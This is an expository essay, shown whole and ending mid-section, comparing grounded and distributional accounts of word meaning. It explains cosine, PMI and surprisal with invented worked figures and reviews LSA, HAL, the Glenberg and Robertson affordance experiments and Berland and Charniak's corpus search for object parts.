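# Grounded and distributional accounts of word meaning: what text alone teaches language models about objects

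## Two accounts of word meaning, and how text is turned into numbers

The distributional account of word meaning is the view that a learner can get a word's meaning from the linguistic contexts in which it occurs. The grounded account is the view that word meaning depends on links to perception, action or the things words refer to. In *Building semantic memory from embodied and distributional language experience*, Davis and Yee (2021) trace the grounded view to John Locke, who thought concepts were built from sensory experience, and the distributional view to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who tied a word's meaning to its use.

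Language models made it possible to test the two accounts. A language model is a program that learns to predict words from the words near them. A text-only model does this without images, sound or physical interaction, so it is close to the kind of learner that could acquire word meaning according to the distributional account but not the grounded one. Names of everyday objects are a good test because people know many such objects largely from handling them. Someone who has used a hammer has felt which end is heavy, how the grip sits in the palm and perhaps how it hurts to hit a thumb, while a text-only model has only what people wrote about hammers.

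### Meaning from the company of words

The American linguist Zellig Harris and the English linguist J. R. Firth usually share the credit for the distributional account, though their ideas were rather different.

Harris's version, from a 1954 article, is that if words A and B differ more in meaning than A and C do, the surroundings of A and B will often differ more too. *The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) quotes the short form: "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) retells Harris's own example, which compares "oculist" with "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". The first two appear in almost the same surroundings, while "lawyer" shares only some of them. An analyst who had never met an oculist could infer from this that the word means much the same as "eye-doctor". Harris did not think the inference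 was always safe. He pointed out that "bumped into a pole" can describe a minor accident or meeting an East European.

For physical objects, the strongest form of the distributional account starts from Harris's concession that events outside language influence what people say. On Sahlgren's reading, Harris thought that every such influence has a correlate in the distribution of words. People use hammers and talk about them, so if Harris was right, the weight of the head should show up in text as a tendency of "hammer" to appear near "heavy", "swing" and "smash". A large enough collection of text should hold a trace of anything about hammers that affects what people say. But it may lack what people leave unsaid because everyone already knows it, a gap that researchers call reporting bias.

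Sahlgren's conclusion is bolder. He draws on the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word gets its value only from its differences from other words. French "mouton" can refer to the same animal as English "sheep", but English also has "mutton", so the two words do not occupy the same place in their languages. If meaning consists of such relations, a model of word patterns leaves nothing out, and Sahlgren calls the complaint that it ignores the world irrelevant. Distributional models, he writes, capture "the meanings that are in the text". His position is consistent, but he answers the complaint by using a narrower sense of "meaning". We would still have to test whether a text-only model can tell which end of a hammer to hold.

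Firth wrote "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis* (1957), after examples such as "You silly ass!". A little later he noted that "cow" keeps company with "milk" and "milking", while "tigress" and "lioness" do not. He claimed only that such habitual company gives part of a word's meaning. His theory also included a "context of situation", which covered the people present, what they say and do, the relevant objects, and the effect of the words. A hammer lying on the bench would belong to the context of the word "hammer", so Firth was closer to the grounded account than his well-known sentence suggests. Brunila and LaViolette argue that computational linguists have cited Firth and Harris for decades without engaging closely with either, and they seem right.

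### Meaning from contact with things

In the best-known argument for grounding, the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary (*The Symbol Grounding Problem*, 1990). The learner looks up one string of characters, finds more characters, looks those up, and never arrives at what anything means. Harnad thought that a person who already had a first language might just manage it. Cryptologists do something similar with ancient scripts, using a language they already know, knowledge of the world and statistics on word frequency. He thought that a person with no first language could not. In a footnote, Harnad adds that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. The footnote is relevant to language models because they learn from large collections of text rather than a dictionary.

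How strongly Harnad's argument applies to language models is open to dispute. It was about symbol systems, machines that combine arbitrary tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. His definition excluded neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections among many simple units, and he even proposed using them to link names to things. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) also limits Harnad's argument to symbol systems. It contrasts the argument with John Searle's Chinese Room, an older thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules. Searle meant his conclusion to cover neural networks as well.

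A language model is a neural network, so the 1990 argument, read literally, does not apply to it. But the model is still trained only on symbols, and one can still ask where any contact with hammers would come from. The network does get a great deal of information about frequencies, which the dictionary learner lacks and which Harnad lists among the cryptologist's aids. His argument rests on the intuition that frequencies could never replace the cryptologist's first language. He does not derive this intuition from anything more basic.

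*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) still uses this intuition. It describes asking university students what "red" means. They answer that it is a colour, or mention wavelengths and the cells of the eye. A small child can pick out red things without knowing any of this.

In Harnad's account, grounding begins when a person forms copies of what reaches the senses, good enough to tell one horse from another. From many such copies, the person learns the features that distinguish horses from everything they might be confused with, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. Grounded names can then be combined to define new ones. If "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded, then "zebra", defined as a horse with stripes, is grounded too, and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from the definition.

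On this account, text can still teach a lot. A person who knows hammers can learn "mallet" from one good sentence. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) observes that a reader stops circling from definition to definition once they have enough grounded words, which leaves the question of how many are enough. In his version of the grounded account, Harnad denies only that word meaning can start without any grounded words.

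Barsalou (1999), in *Perceptual symbol systems*, made the larger claim that concepts are built from stored parts of perceptual experience. When someone perceives a thing, a state arises in the brain's systems for sensing and moving. Attention selects part of that state, and memory stores it. The entry on grounded cognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains the rest using a dog, and the same explanation works for a hammer. Memories of the hammer's weight, jolt and noise collect over many occasions, perhaps with the word as a label. When the person later thinks about a hammer, they replay some of these memories, a process called simulation. On this view, a person needs no separate store of amodal symbols, which are symbols that carry no sensory information. The same entry describes a continuing dispute over whether the brain has such symbols, and a common compromise in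 which they play the central role and simulation a peripheral one.

Davis and Yee review the evidence for Barsalou's account. Brain areas that people use to perceive colour also become active when they recall an object's colour, at least when the perceptual task is demanding enough to show the overlap. Critics reply that this activity may be a by-product that occurs after the brain has already processed the meaning. It is harder to explain in this way why patients with Parkinson's disease, which impairs the motor system, have more trouble than others their age with words and sentences about bodily action. But most of these effects are small, and patients with damage to motor areas do not completely lose the ability to identify a hammer. Davis and Yee answer that knowledge of a hammer is spread over several senses, so much of it survives the loss of one, and that some of it comes from language.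 Their last point agrees with a good part of the distributional account.

For objects, the grounded account is strongest with actions that nobody has described. A person who needs to reach a ball under a sofa and has a hammer nearby can see that the hammer will work, even if nobody has ever written about using one that way. Glenberg and Robertson based their 2000 experiments on cases like this.

### Three claims to keep apart

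In *Distributional Semantics*, Lenci and Sahlgren describe their field as a theoretical model, a practical method, a computational framework and a cognitive hypothesis. Because the name covers all four, a writer can easily argue for one claim and believe they have shown another. There are at least three such claims: that text carries information about objects, that people learn or use word meanings through that information, and that a system with that information understands the words.

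To test whether text carries information about objects, an experimenter can take a fact about hammers, such as that the head is harder than the handle, and look for a procedure that recovers it from word patterns alone. If the procedure works, and the answer did not come from another source, the text contained the information. A failure shows much less, because a better procedure or a larger collection of text may succeed. Reports of failure therefore need to include the date and the name of the model.

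We need evidence about people, such as that from patients with Parkinson's disease, to tell whether people learn that way. This evidence has no bearing on what a machine could learn from text. It is more tempting to draw conclusions about people from machines. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* takes the success of distributional models to suggest that people acquire a significant portion of their word knowledge from co-occurrence, though it adds that nobody yet knows how this fits into a general theory of meaning. The suggestion is reasonable but weaker than it sounds, because a machine may reach the same answers in a different way, and from far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime.

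Understanding is the hardest of the three to test, because the two camps disagree about what would count. Carrying information is not enough, since tree rings carry information about past rainfall and nobody thinks trees understand the weather. Harnad allowed that a machine might do everything its builders wanted with symbols that meant nothing to it. He regarded grounding as a problem for models of the mind, not for AI in general, though he expected grounded machines to perform better at some things. His behavioural test was whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its words refer to. A text-only model can attempt to describe them, but without senses it cannot attempt to discriminate or identify them. Sahlgren, who puts the meaning in the text, would not consider that a defect. He and Harnad could therefore agree on a model's test score and still disagree about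 whether it understands "hammer".

### What there is to know about a hammer

Knowledge of an object comes in several kinds, and a model may do well on one and badly on another.

A part is a component of the object. A hammer has a head and a handle, and many have a claw for pulling nails. The part-whole relation is also called meronymy. A physical property is true of the object or its material whether or not anyone is using it. For example, a hammer's steel head is hard and dense, and most of the hammer's weight is at one end. Typical use is what people normally make or use the object for, which for a hammer is driving nails.

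An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a given body, whether or not it is the object's typical use. The term comes from the psychologist James Gibson, and Harnad describes affordances as stable features of sensory input that a creature detects through the movements they "afford". A hammer affords swinging, propping a window open and weighing down a map. The definition includes the body because most adults can swing a sledgehammer and no toddler can. Some affordances are also novel uses, meaning uses that people rarely or never describe in text. Lifting a hot bucket by sliding a hammer's handle under its wire, to avoid a burn, may be one.

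These kinds depend on each other. The handle can lift the bucket because it is long, stiff and narrow enough to pass under the wire, and because wood conducts heat badly. Someone can work out this use from knowledge of the parts and properties, but not from a list of typical uses, however long. So a model that correctly reports that hammers drive nails has shown that it knows a typical use, but not that it could work out how to lift the bucket.

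### From sentences to counts

To use text as evidence, a researcher first has to turn it into numbers. The simplest way is to count how often each of a chosen set of context words appears near the word of interest in a collection of text. "Near" may mean in the same document, in the same sentence, or within a few words on either side. Sahlgren lists windows from three words up to a hundred and finds that researchers seldom give a theoretical reason for their choice. There is some evidence for small windows. In a 1955 study that he cites, people could nearly always tell which sense of an ambiguous word was meant when they saw only the two words before it and the two after.

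The counts for one word form a list of numbers, called a vector. The figures in the following example are invented. Suppose that the context words are "swing", "grip" and "rust", and that "hammer" occurs eight times near "swing", four times near "grip" and once near "rust". The vector for "hammer" is then (8, 4, 1). Suppose also that the collection has 10,000 sentences and that "hammer" occurs in 100 of them.

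| Word | Counts near swing, grip, rust | Cosine with hammer | Sentences with the word | Of these, also with hammer | PMI with hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mallet | 6, 4, 0 | 0.99 | 20 | 1 | 2.3 |
| handle | 2, 8, 1 | 0.66 | 200 | 5 | 1.3 |
| nail | 1, 0, 8 | 0.22 | 100 | 12 | 3.6 |

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. For vectors a and b, with n numbers each,

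cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖), where ‖a‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²).

For "hammer" and "mallet", the numerator is 8×6 + 4×4 + 1×0 = 64. The vectors' lengths are √81 = 9 and √52 ≈ 7.21, so the cosine is 64 / (9 × 7.21) ≈ 0.99. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and the lowest possible value here is 0 because counts are never negative. Dividing by the lengths removes the effect of word frequency, so a word whose counts were all a tenth of those for "hammer" would have a cosine of 1 with it.

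Later models learn their numbers instead of counting. They adjust the numbers until they predict words well, and the numbers no longer stand for particular context words. The vector a model uses to represent a word, including a learned one, is called an embedding. Researchers compare learned embeddings by cosine in the same way, but the numbers can be negative, so the cosine can be as low as −1. The words with the highest cosines to "hammer" make up its embedding neighbourhood.

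Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, starts from sentence-level co-occurrence, that is, how often two words appear in the same sentence. It compares this with what chance would produce:

PMI(x, y) = log₂( P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ).

Here P(x) is the share of sentences that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. "Hammer" and "nail" each occur in one sentence out of a hundred, so if they were independent, they would occur together in about one of the 10,000 sentences. They occur together in 12, a ratio of 12, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio gives a PMI of about 3.6. "Hammer" and "handle" would occur together in two sentences by chance but do so in five, a ratio of 2.5 and a PMI of about 1.3. A PMI of 0 means that two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts.

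PMI is unreliable for rare words. "Mallet" is so rare that the number of shared sentences expected by chance is only 0.2, so a single actual one gives it a PMI of 2.3, higher than that of "handle". A second would raise its PMI to 3.3, and with none the formula would give minus infinity.

Cosine ranks the words mallet, handle, nail, while PMI ranks them nail, mallet, handle, because the two measures use different facts. Cosine compares which other words two words occur with, so it tends to favour words that could replace each other in a sentence, even if they never appear together. PMI gives higher scores to words that do appear together. This difference is Sahlgren's central point, and he supports it with data from ten million words of English at high-school level. When he compared words by the passages of about 150 words in which they occurred, the neighbours of "knife" included "cut" and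 "blade", along with Noni and Nimuk, a boy and his dog from a story in which a knife is important. When he compared them by the two words on either side, the neighbours were "hammer", "shovel", "spoon", "pencil" and "hat".

So the choice of measure broadly decides whether companions or substitutes rank highest, but it does not label them. Readers know that a mallet is a substitute for a hammer, a handle is part of one, and a nail is what a hammer strikes, but the table does not contain this information. No cut-off would recover it either. "Handle" ranks second on one measure and last on the other, and a cosine of 0.66 does not show that one thing is part of another. Sahlgren's companions of "knife" include a part (the blade), an action and a dog.

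Models that predict words in whole sentences allow another measure, surprisal. If a model gives the word w the probability P(w | c) after the context c, then

surprisal(w | c) = −log₂ P(w | c).

A word to which the model gives probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. PMI is the difference between two surprisals. In the invented collection, finding "hammer" in a sentence has a surprisal of log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. If the sentence is known to contain "nail", the surprisal falls to about 3.06 bits, because 12 of the 100 "nail" sentences also contain "hammer". The PMI of the pair is the difference, about 3.58 bits.

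Surprisal has the advantage that it applies to a described situation, so an experimenter can test a model on a use as well as on a word. Suppose, again with invented figures, that after "She drove the nail in with a" some model gives "hammer" 1 bit and both "rock" and "scarf" 10 bits, although a rock will drive a nail and a scarf will not. The model may have given "rock" a low probability because people seldom write about using one, and "scarf" a low probability because it would not work, or both probabilities may be low only because the uses are rare in text. To tell these possibilities apart, the experimenter needs sentences in which the workable use and the unworkable one are equally rare.

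## The first tests with new uses of familiar objects, 1997 to 2012

In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, Glenberg and Robertson (2000) wrote sentences about new uses of familiar objects, pairing workable and unworkable uses that scored the same on a measure computed from text. They were testing claims about Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA) and the Hyperspace Analogue to Language (HAL), two systems that psychologists had built as models of how people store word meanings.

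### How LSA and HAL build word vectors

LSA starts from a table of word counts. For *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) took 30,473 articles from an encyclopedia for young students and kept at most the first 2,000 characters of each. Each article has a column in the table, and each of the 60,768 words that appeared in at least two articles has a row. Each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the article, so the table does not record word order.

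They then reweighted the counts. If word i occurs fᵢⱼ times in article j, the new entry is

xᵢⱼ = ln(1 + fᵢⱼ) / Hᵢ, where Hᵢ = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

and pᵢⱼ is the share of the word's occurrences that fall in article j. Because of the logarithm, the tenth "hammer" in an article counts for less than the first. Hᵢ is the word's entropy, which is high for words that occur evenly across many articles. Dividing by it shrinks the entries for words like "the", which reveal almost nothing about an article's topic.

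The last step is singular value decomposition, which rewrites the table X as a product of three matrices, X = UΣVᵀ. The middle matrix ranks a new set of dimensions by how much of the table's variation each accounts for. Landauer and Dumais kept the top 300 or so, which reduced each word from 30,473 numbers to about 300. They then compared words by the cosine between their vectors.

Landauer and Dumais use a story to explain why discarding dimensions can help. Jack looks down from a hill at three houses and tells Jill by phone that A is 5 units from B and 5 from C, while B and C are 8 apart. Jill draws a triangle, but Jack then mentions that the houses stand on a straight road. No straight line fits 5, 5 and 8, so Jill changes the distances to 4.5, 4.5 and 9, which are probably closer to the truth. Reducing the whole vocabulary to 300 dimensions corrects the raw counts in a similar way. "Gears"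 and "brakes" may seldom appear in the same article, but both appear in articles with "cars", and the reduction brings their vectors closer together.

Landauer and Dumais tested LSA on 80 synonym questions from an English examination for foreign students, taking the option with the highest cosine to the word in question as LSA's answer. LSA scored 64.4%, while applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%. Compression greatly affected LSA's score. After a correction for guessing, it was about 53% with 300 dimensions, 16% with no compression and 13% with two or three dimensions.

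HAL uses a narrower context and keeps track of word order. In Lund and Burgess's *Producing high-dimensional semantic spaces from lexical co-occurrence* (1996), a window moves through the text one word at a time, and words inside it score higher the closer together they are. Their example uses a window of five on "the horse raced past the barn fell". Counting back from "barn", "the" scores 5, "past" 4, "raced" 3, "horse" 2, and the first "the" 1, so the row for "barn" has a 6 under "the". The column for "barn" records the words that follow it in the same way.

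Lund and Burgess moved a ten-word window through about 160 million words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. The vocabulary had roughly 70,000 words, so joining a word's row and column in the table of co-occurrence counts gave it a vector of about 140,000 numbers. They scaled all the vectors to the same length and looked for the shortest straight-line distances between them. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so ranking by distance gives the same order as ranking by cosine.

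The nearest neighbours of "jugs" were "juice", "butter", "vinegar", "bottles" and "cans". Those of "cardboard" were "plastic", "rubber", "glass", "thin" and "tiny". Someone who had never touched cardboard might at least guess from these that it was a material. "Road" and "street" had very similar vectors although people seldom use them together. Lund and Burgess concluded that HAL finds words that can replace each other, giving the example of a child who sleeps on a bed or on a table. Both sentences are acceptable English, but they differ in affordance, because a bed is better suited to sleeping than a table.

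Landauer and Dumais made the boldest claim for this kind of model, which was that people may well infer "the vast majority of referential meaning" from experience with words alone. They allowed that words must "touch reality at least occasionally", but thought that a little contact would help a lot. The model had already learned from text to place "rabbit" near "animal", "furry" and "ears", so they reasoned that adding some pictures to the table as extra columns should be enough to connect the word with rabbits. Glenberg and Robertson objected that somebody would have to tell the program which pictures contained rabbits, and that person would already have done the grounding.

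Landauer and Dumais's claim about reference was a conjecture, and the synonym test gives it little support. The test measures whether LSA can find which of four words is nearest in meaning to a given word. When they compared LSA's learning with that of schoolchildren, they explicitly left out knowledge of reference.

### Leaves, newspapers and ceiling tiles

In Glenberg and Robertson's rival account, the Indexical Hypothesis, a reader understands a sentence through three processes. In their example, "Jareb stood on the chair to change the light bulb," the reader first ties "the chair" to an actual chair, or to a stored perceptual representation of one in Barsalou's sense. The reader then derives the chair's affordances, such as standing on it. Finally, the reader uses syntax to combine the affordances of the chair and the person into an action a body could carry out, so that Jareb ends up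 on the chair and not underneath it. If Jareb is a pet fish, the affordances do not combine and the sentence makes no sense.

The opening example is a man who has waded barefoot in a lake and dries his feet with either his shirt or his glasses. In latent semantic analysis (LSA), "shirt" and "glasses" are about equally related to "dry". Readers accept the shirt but reject the glasses, unless they learn that he was wearing a huge pair carved out of sponge as a joke.

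In their first experiment, Glenberg and Robertson gave 24 students 18 short scenarios, each with three versions. In one scenario, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip, so she fills an old sweater with leaves, water or clothes. In another, Mike is freezing in the wind and cannot afford a scarf, so he covers his face with a newspaper, a matchbook or a ski mask. They called the unusual but workable version (leaves or the newspaper) "afforded" and the unworkable one (water or the matchbook) "nonafforded". In the "related" version (clothes or the ski mask), the use works and the key words, such as "face" and "ski-mask", also have a fairly high cosine in LSA. Students rated all three versions from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible).

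| Version | Example | LSA cosine of the two key words | LSA cosine of sentence and setting | Sensibility, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afforded | newspaper over the face | .06 | .42 | 4.32 |
| Nonafforded | matchbook over the face | .06 | .43 | 1.31 |
| Related | ski mask over the face | .25 | .43 | 6.10 |

The figures are averages over the 18 scenarios. The ratings come from students who judged how sensible each sentence was before judging how easily they could imagine the scene, and students who did the tasks in the other order gave similar ratings. Within each version, LSA's cosines did not significantly predict which sentences people found sensible, while the imagining ratings correlated with the sensibility ratings at .90 or more. Glenberg and Robertson count this correlation in favour of their hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people gave both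 ratings and "Can you imagine it?" may be nearly the same question as "Does it make sense?"

The second experiment used each object in both roles, to rule out the possibility that matchbooks and water were just odd things to mention. In one scenario, Kate is cleaning her kitchen after a party. In the afforded versions, she gets down on her hands and knees to scrape beer stains off the floor tile, or pushes a broom up in the air to get gum off the ceiling tile. The nonafforded versions swap the two tiles. Forty students each read one version of 17 such scenarios. Those who rated sensibility first gave the afforded sentences an average of 5.34 and the nonafforded ones 2.25. The average LSA cosines with the setting were .31 for the afforded sentences and .30 for the nonafforded ones.

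The third experiment used nouns as verbs. In one story, Lori's new table slopes because one leg is short, and she notices a pile of hardcover books. The test sentence is "She booked the leg." In another, Sebastian rolls up his *Newsweek* and waits for a fly to land, and the test sentence is "He magazined it." Students gave the intended meaning for 96% of these sentences. When the story gave the object no such role, students' ratings of how sensible the sentences were fell from 4.12 to 2.06 for wholly new verbs like "magazined", but LSA's cosines hardly changed. Among the sentences that fitted their stories, higher cosines went with lower ratings (a correlation of −.55). Pooling different kinds of verb probably explains some of this, because familiar verbs such as "slimed" had both the lowest average cosine and the highest ratings.

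### What the matched sentences can show

Glenberg and Robertson wrote their sentences so that LSA would give the workable and unworkable versions about the same cosine. LSA's failure to separate them was therefore a condition of the experiment, and the finding was that people separate them easily. This is a good argument against LSA's cosine as a model of how people judge sentences. It does not show how often LSA would go wrong on new uses that nobody had selected this way, or whether another procedure could get the right answers from the same text. The experiments therefore support a much narrower conclusion than the one Glenberg and Robertson drew, which was that no system of ungrounded symbols could be an adequate basis for meaning.

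The cosines were also a poor way to find the answer. LSA represents a sentence by the average of its word vectors, so changing one word in a long sentence barely changes the average. Glenberg and Robertson acknowledge this, so in the first experiment they also measured the cosine between key words such as "face" and "newspaper". But whether a newspaper will keep the wind off a face depends on its size and how it bends, and a single number for how similarly people use the two words is unlikely to reflect either.

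The problem is worse in the second experiment. Kneeling to scrape the ceiling tile is wrong because "hands and knees" clashes with "ceiling", and both are in the same sentence. Glenberg and Robertson compared that whole sentence with the setting, which mentions a kitchen, some cleaning and a party. Comparing "ceiling" with "hands and knees" might have worked better, even with the methods available in 2000, but they report no such comparison. Readers can also learn from text that ceilings are overhead.

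The uses may not have been new to text either. The experimenters tried to choose uses they had rarely or never come across, and they took the low cosines as further evidence that the words belonged to unrelated contexts. That may be true of the collection LSA was trained on. But cyclists have long stuffed newspaper under their jerseys to keep out the wind, and a large enough collection will contain an account of this. A model trained on such a collection could accept Mike's use of newspaper without having to work out that newspaper blocks wind.

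Glenberg and Robertson anticipated two defenses of LSA. The first was that they had used the wrong number of dimensions. They replied that, in the pillow and newspaper examples, reducing the dimensions from 419 to 50 raised all the cosines but left the afforded and nonafforded sentences close together and in the same order. The second was that a different collection of text would help. They replied with an example from the encyclopedia version, where the cosine with a sentence introducing classical conditioning was .36 for a sentence about pairing "two types of stimuli" and .38 for one about pairing "two types of Pavlov".

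The Pavlov example is the paper's strongest evidence against LSA as an account of sentences, but it also weakens Glenberg and Robertson's diagnosis. People don't need bodily experience to notice that Pavlov does not come in types. LSA misses the error because an average of word vectors does not represent how the words fit together, and it may have missed the problem with the matchbook for the same reason.

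They also argued that ungrounded symbols must fail in principle. Suppose a machine stores thousands of facts and searches for a logical path between two objects. Matchbooks are made of cardboard, a mill can recycle cardboard into a large sheet of newsprint, and newsprint can cover a face, so the machine will find a path from matchbook to face that people do not take. They say that adding statistics to favor likely links does not help, because the links that matter depend on the context. For example, breaking a pencil in half ruins the pencil and ramming it through a tennis ball ruins the ball, but together they make a usable spinner for a board game.

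This is a good argument against fixed facts with fixed weights, but it assumes, without showing, that no symbolic procedure could adjust the weights to the situation. The general claim also has a counterexample. When Michaelov, Trott, Bergen and their co-authors reran the experiment with the original materials in 2022, GPT-3, a much larger text-only model, was sensitive to the difference between afforded and nonafforded actions.

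### Replies from the builders of the models

Curt Burgess, who had built HAL with Kevin Lund, replied the same year in *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models* (Burgess, 2000). He complained that Glenberg and Robertson had tested a model without giving it the appropriate experience. He also thought it was a mistake to judge a model of how people represent meanings by how it processes sentences.

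The complaint about processing is a fair defence of HAL. Glenberg and Robertson themselves report that Burgess had offered HAL only as a theory of word meaning. Their conclusions also cover HAL, although all their cosines come from LSA. The complaint is less convincing as a defence of LSA, because Landauer and Dumais had averaged word vectors into sentence vectors and used the cosines between sentences to predict how well people understood a passage.

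The strength of Burgess's complaint about experience depends on what experience the model lacked. If it lacked text about wind, newspapers and faces, Burgess was in effect predicting that larger collections of text would solve the problem. If it lacked what the students had learned from holding newspapers in the wind, he was conceding much of the grounded account. Glenberg and Robertson had pointed out in advance that the students had no experience of sweaters full of leaves either, but the students had worn sweaters and walked through leaves.

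Landauer's commentary on Barsalou's 1999 article, *Latent semantic analysis (LSA), a disembodied learning machine, acquires human word meaning* (1999), calls the importance of embodiment and grounding "exaggerated". It offers LSA as a counterexample to the idea that nothing without a human body could learn human-like knowledge. The results of 2000 undermine this counterexample, at least for sentences about what people can do with things. They do not refute the general thesis that a system without a body could learn such knowledge, because one successful system trained on text would be enough to establish it.

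### Vehicles without names

In *Constraint on covariation*, Glenberg and Mehta (2008) gave people the kind of information that LSA gets. Over several weeks they recorded 102 two-wheeled vehicles on and around a university campus, including road bikes, scooters, motorcycles and mopeds. They coded each for 29 features, such as whether it was noisy, had a mirror or needed keys. Students then saw the vehicles one at a time as patterns of lit and unlit buttons on a screen. The buttons had no names, but the screen showed which groups of them stood for visible features, sounds and so on. The students had to learn which buttons tended to light up together, and could move on only after getting at least nine out of twelve right on each of two tests of those patterns.

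The 43 students who finished had studied for about half an hour on average. Glenberg and Mehta then asked them whether they had been studying celestial objects, geological features, mammals, single-celled organisms, furniture or two-wheeled vehicles. About 5% of them (about two students) correctly chose vehicles, compared with 12% (about four) of the 33 control students, who had studied no patterns and were guessing for a small cash prize. The learners did no better than the guessers, though the difference was too small to show that they did reliably worse.

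Glenberg and Mehta next tested whether knowing some of the names would help learners work out the rest. They revealed most of the names and asked about the remaining buttons, counting an answer as correct if it belonged to the right broad class, motorised or human-powered. Learners still did about as well as controls. In a second experiment, the names of 14 of the features and three kinds of vehicle stayed on the screen throughout the learning, which made the task more like reading a text with some unknown words. Learners were right 59% of the time about the unnamed vehicles and 64% about the unnamed features, compared with 62% and 59% for controls.

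The learners may not have picked up much of the pattern. A student who guessed would pass a twelve-question test about 7% of the time. Students in the first experiment needed eight attempts on average to pass the harder test, and someone guessing every time would have about a 45% chance of passing at least once in eight attempts. Glenberg and Mehta calculated a 31% chance by assuming five attempts, which is close to the average for the second experiment. The learners studied between attempts and probably learned something, but their average score when they passed was only about 9.5 out of 12.

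The more serious problem is that the data in the second experiment contained the answer. The button for "keys needed" would light up for motorcycles but not for road bikes, and the screen named both kinds of vehicle. Anyone who counted how often the button lit up for each would have matched the button to the motorised vehicles. So the experiment shows that people are bad at extracting this information in half an hour of looking at buttons. It gives no reason to think that the information was missing or that a machine could not use it.

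A learner with far more data would be in a different position from the students, who saw patterns from a table of 2,958 yes-or-no entries (102 × 29). Landauer and Dumais, who trained LSA on 4.6 million words, had already warned that small, made-up samples might fail to show the effect, because it depends on very many weak constraints acting together. They compared these constraints to bolts in a frame of three beams. With two corners bolted, the angles can still change, but a third bolt fixes them all.

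More data would not obviously help the students answer the question about celestial objects and furniture, because they had to connect a pattern of buttons to words that had played no part in the learning. Harnad's dictionary reader is in a similar position. A test never requires a text-only model to make that kind of connection, because the questions and answer options use the same words as its training text. The model can choose "two-wheeled vehicle" because "vehicle" appeared in thousands of the sentences it trained on. That choice does not show whether the model has connected the word to actual vehicles.

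Glenberg and Mehta predicted that distributional analyses would never be completely successful, however large the collection of text, partly because people keep finding new uses for things. A credit card can rule a straight line or serve as a fan, but its past appearances in text will be nearly irrelevant when someone first thinks of these uses. They also held that patterns among words result from meaning and do not create it. For example, "rabbit" appears with certain words because those words are useful for describing rabbits. They are probably right about the direction of cause, but that does not make text a worse source of information, because an effect can be good evidence of its cause, as smoke is of fire.

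### A little perception, spread by text

A 2012 model combined the two sources by using text together with feature norms, which are lists of properties that people wrote down for everyday concepts. When a word had no norms, the model inferred its likely perceptual features from other words, giving more weight to words used in similar ways. If "newspaper" had no norms, for example, it could get features from words such as "magazine" and "paper". The model's scores for Glenberg and Robertson's items followed the same order as the students' ratings, with related uses first, then afforded uses, then nonafforded ones.

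The 2012 result leaves open whether LSA had lacked perception or only sentences stating obvious facts that people seldom write down. A supporter of the grounded account can reasonably say that text had to be supplemented with information from perception, but that information also came as words. People who write norms list properties they would hardly ever mention otherwise, such as that a newspaper is flat or that a sweater is soft, because the experimenter has asked them to.

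## What sentences state about parts and uses, from 1999

A reader who sees a sentence about the cracked handle of a cup learns that the cup has a handle. LSA and HAL lose that information because they record only that "handle" and "cup" occurred in the same article or a few words apart. A program can instead search text for wording that links two nouns, such as "the handle of the cup", and collect the parts mentioned.

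### Searching text for parts

In *Finding Parts in Very Large Corpora* (1999), Berland and Charniak searched newspaper text for sentences in which a known part and its whole, such as basement and building, appeared close together. They took five wordings from these sentences and tried them on "car". Only the wordings in "the car's trunk" and "the trunk of a car" returned mostly parts. The wording with "in" returned gunmen, cocaine and a houseplant, because cars contain things other than their parts. The plural without an article, as in "basements of buildings", returned words for quantities, because people write phrases like "truckloads of cars" and "dozens of cars".

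They then searched about 100 million words of American news for the two good wordings. Their ranking started from the share of each word's matches that involved the object in question. "Trunk" appeared as a possible part 215 times, 92 of them with "car" (43%). "Engine" appeared 784 times, only 33 of them with "car" (4%), presumably because so many other machines have engines. Like PMI, this share is unreliable for rare words. "Jalopy" scored 100% because it appeared only twice, both times in "a jalopy of a car". Berland and Charniak therefore ranked each word by how far they could be confident that its share exceeded the share of "car" among all the matches. "Trunk" came first, "jalopy" 25th and "engine" 26th. The measure favours parts peculiar to cars, which are not always the most important ones.

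Five people who did not know the purpose of the study judged the results for six nouns (book, building, car, hospital, plant and school). A word counted as a part if most of them accepted it. About 70% of the top 20 words were parts, and about 55% of the top 50. When Berland and Charniak applied the same statistics to the nouns on either side of the object's name, whether or not "of" or an apostrophe linked them, only 8% of the top 50 were parts.

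For "car", the program's top 20 included the wheel, the brake and the windshield. WordNet, a large hand-compiled database of word relations, listed none of these as parts of a car. It did list the door and the engine, which the program ranked lower.

Some of the program's errors came from grammar. It treated "crash" as a verb in "the re-enactment of the car crash" and so recorded a re-enactment as part of a car. Other errors probably arose because newspapers write about buildings more often when they are damaged than when they are intact. The top-ranked part of a building was "rubble", and "wreckage", "debris" and "ruin" were also in the top 50.

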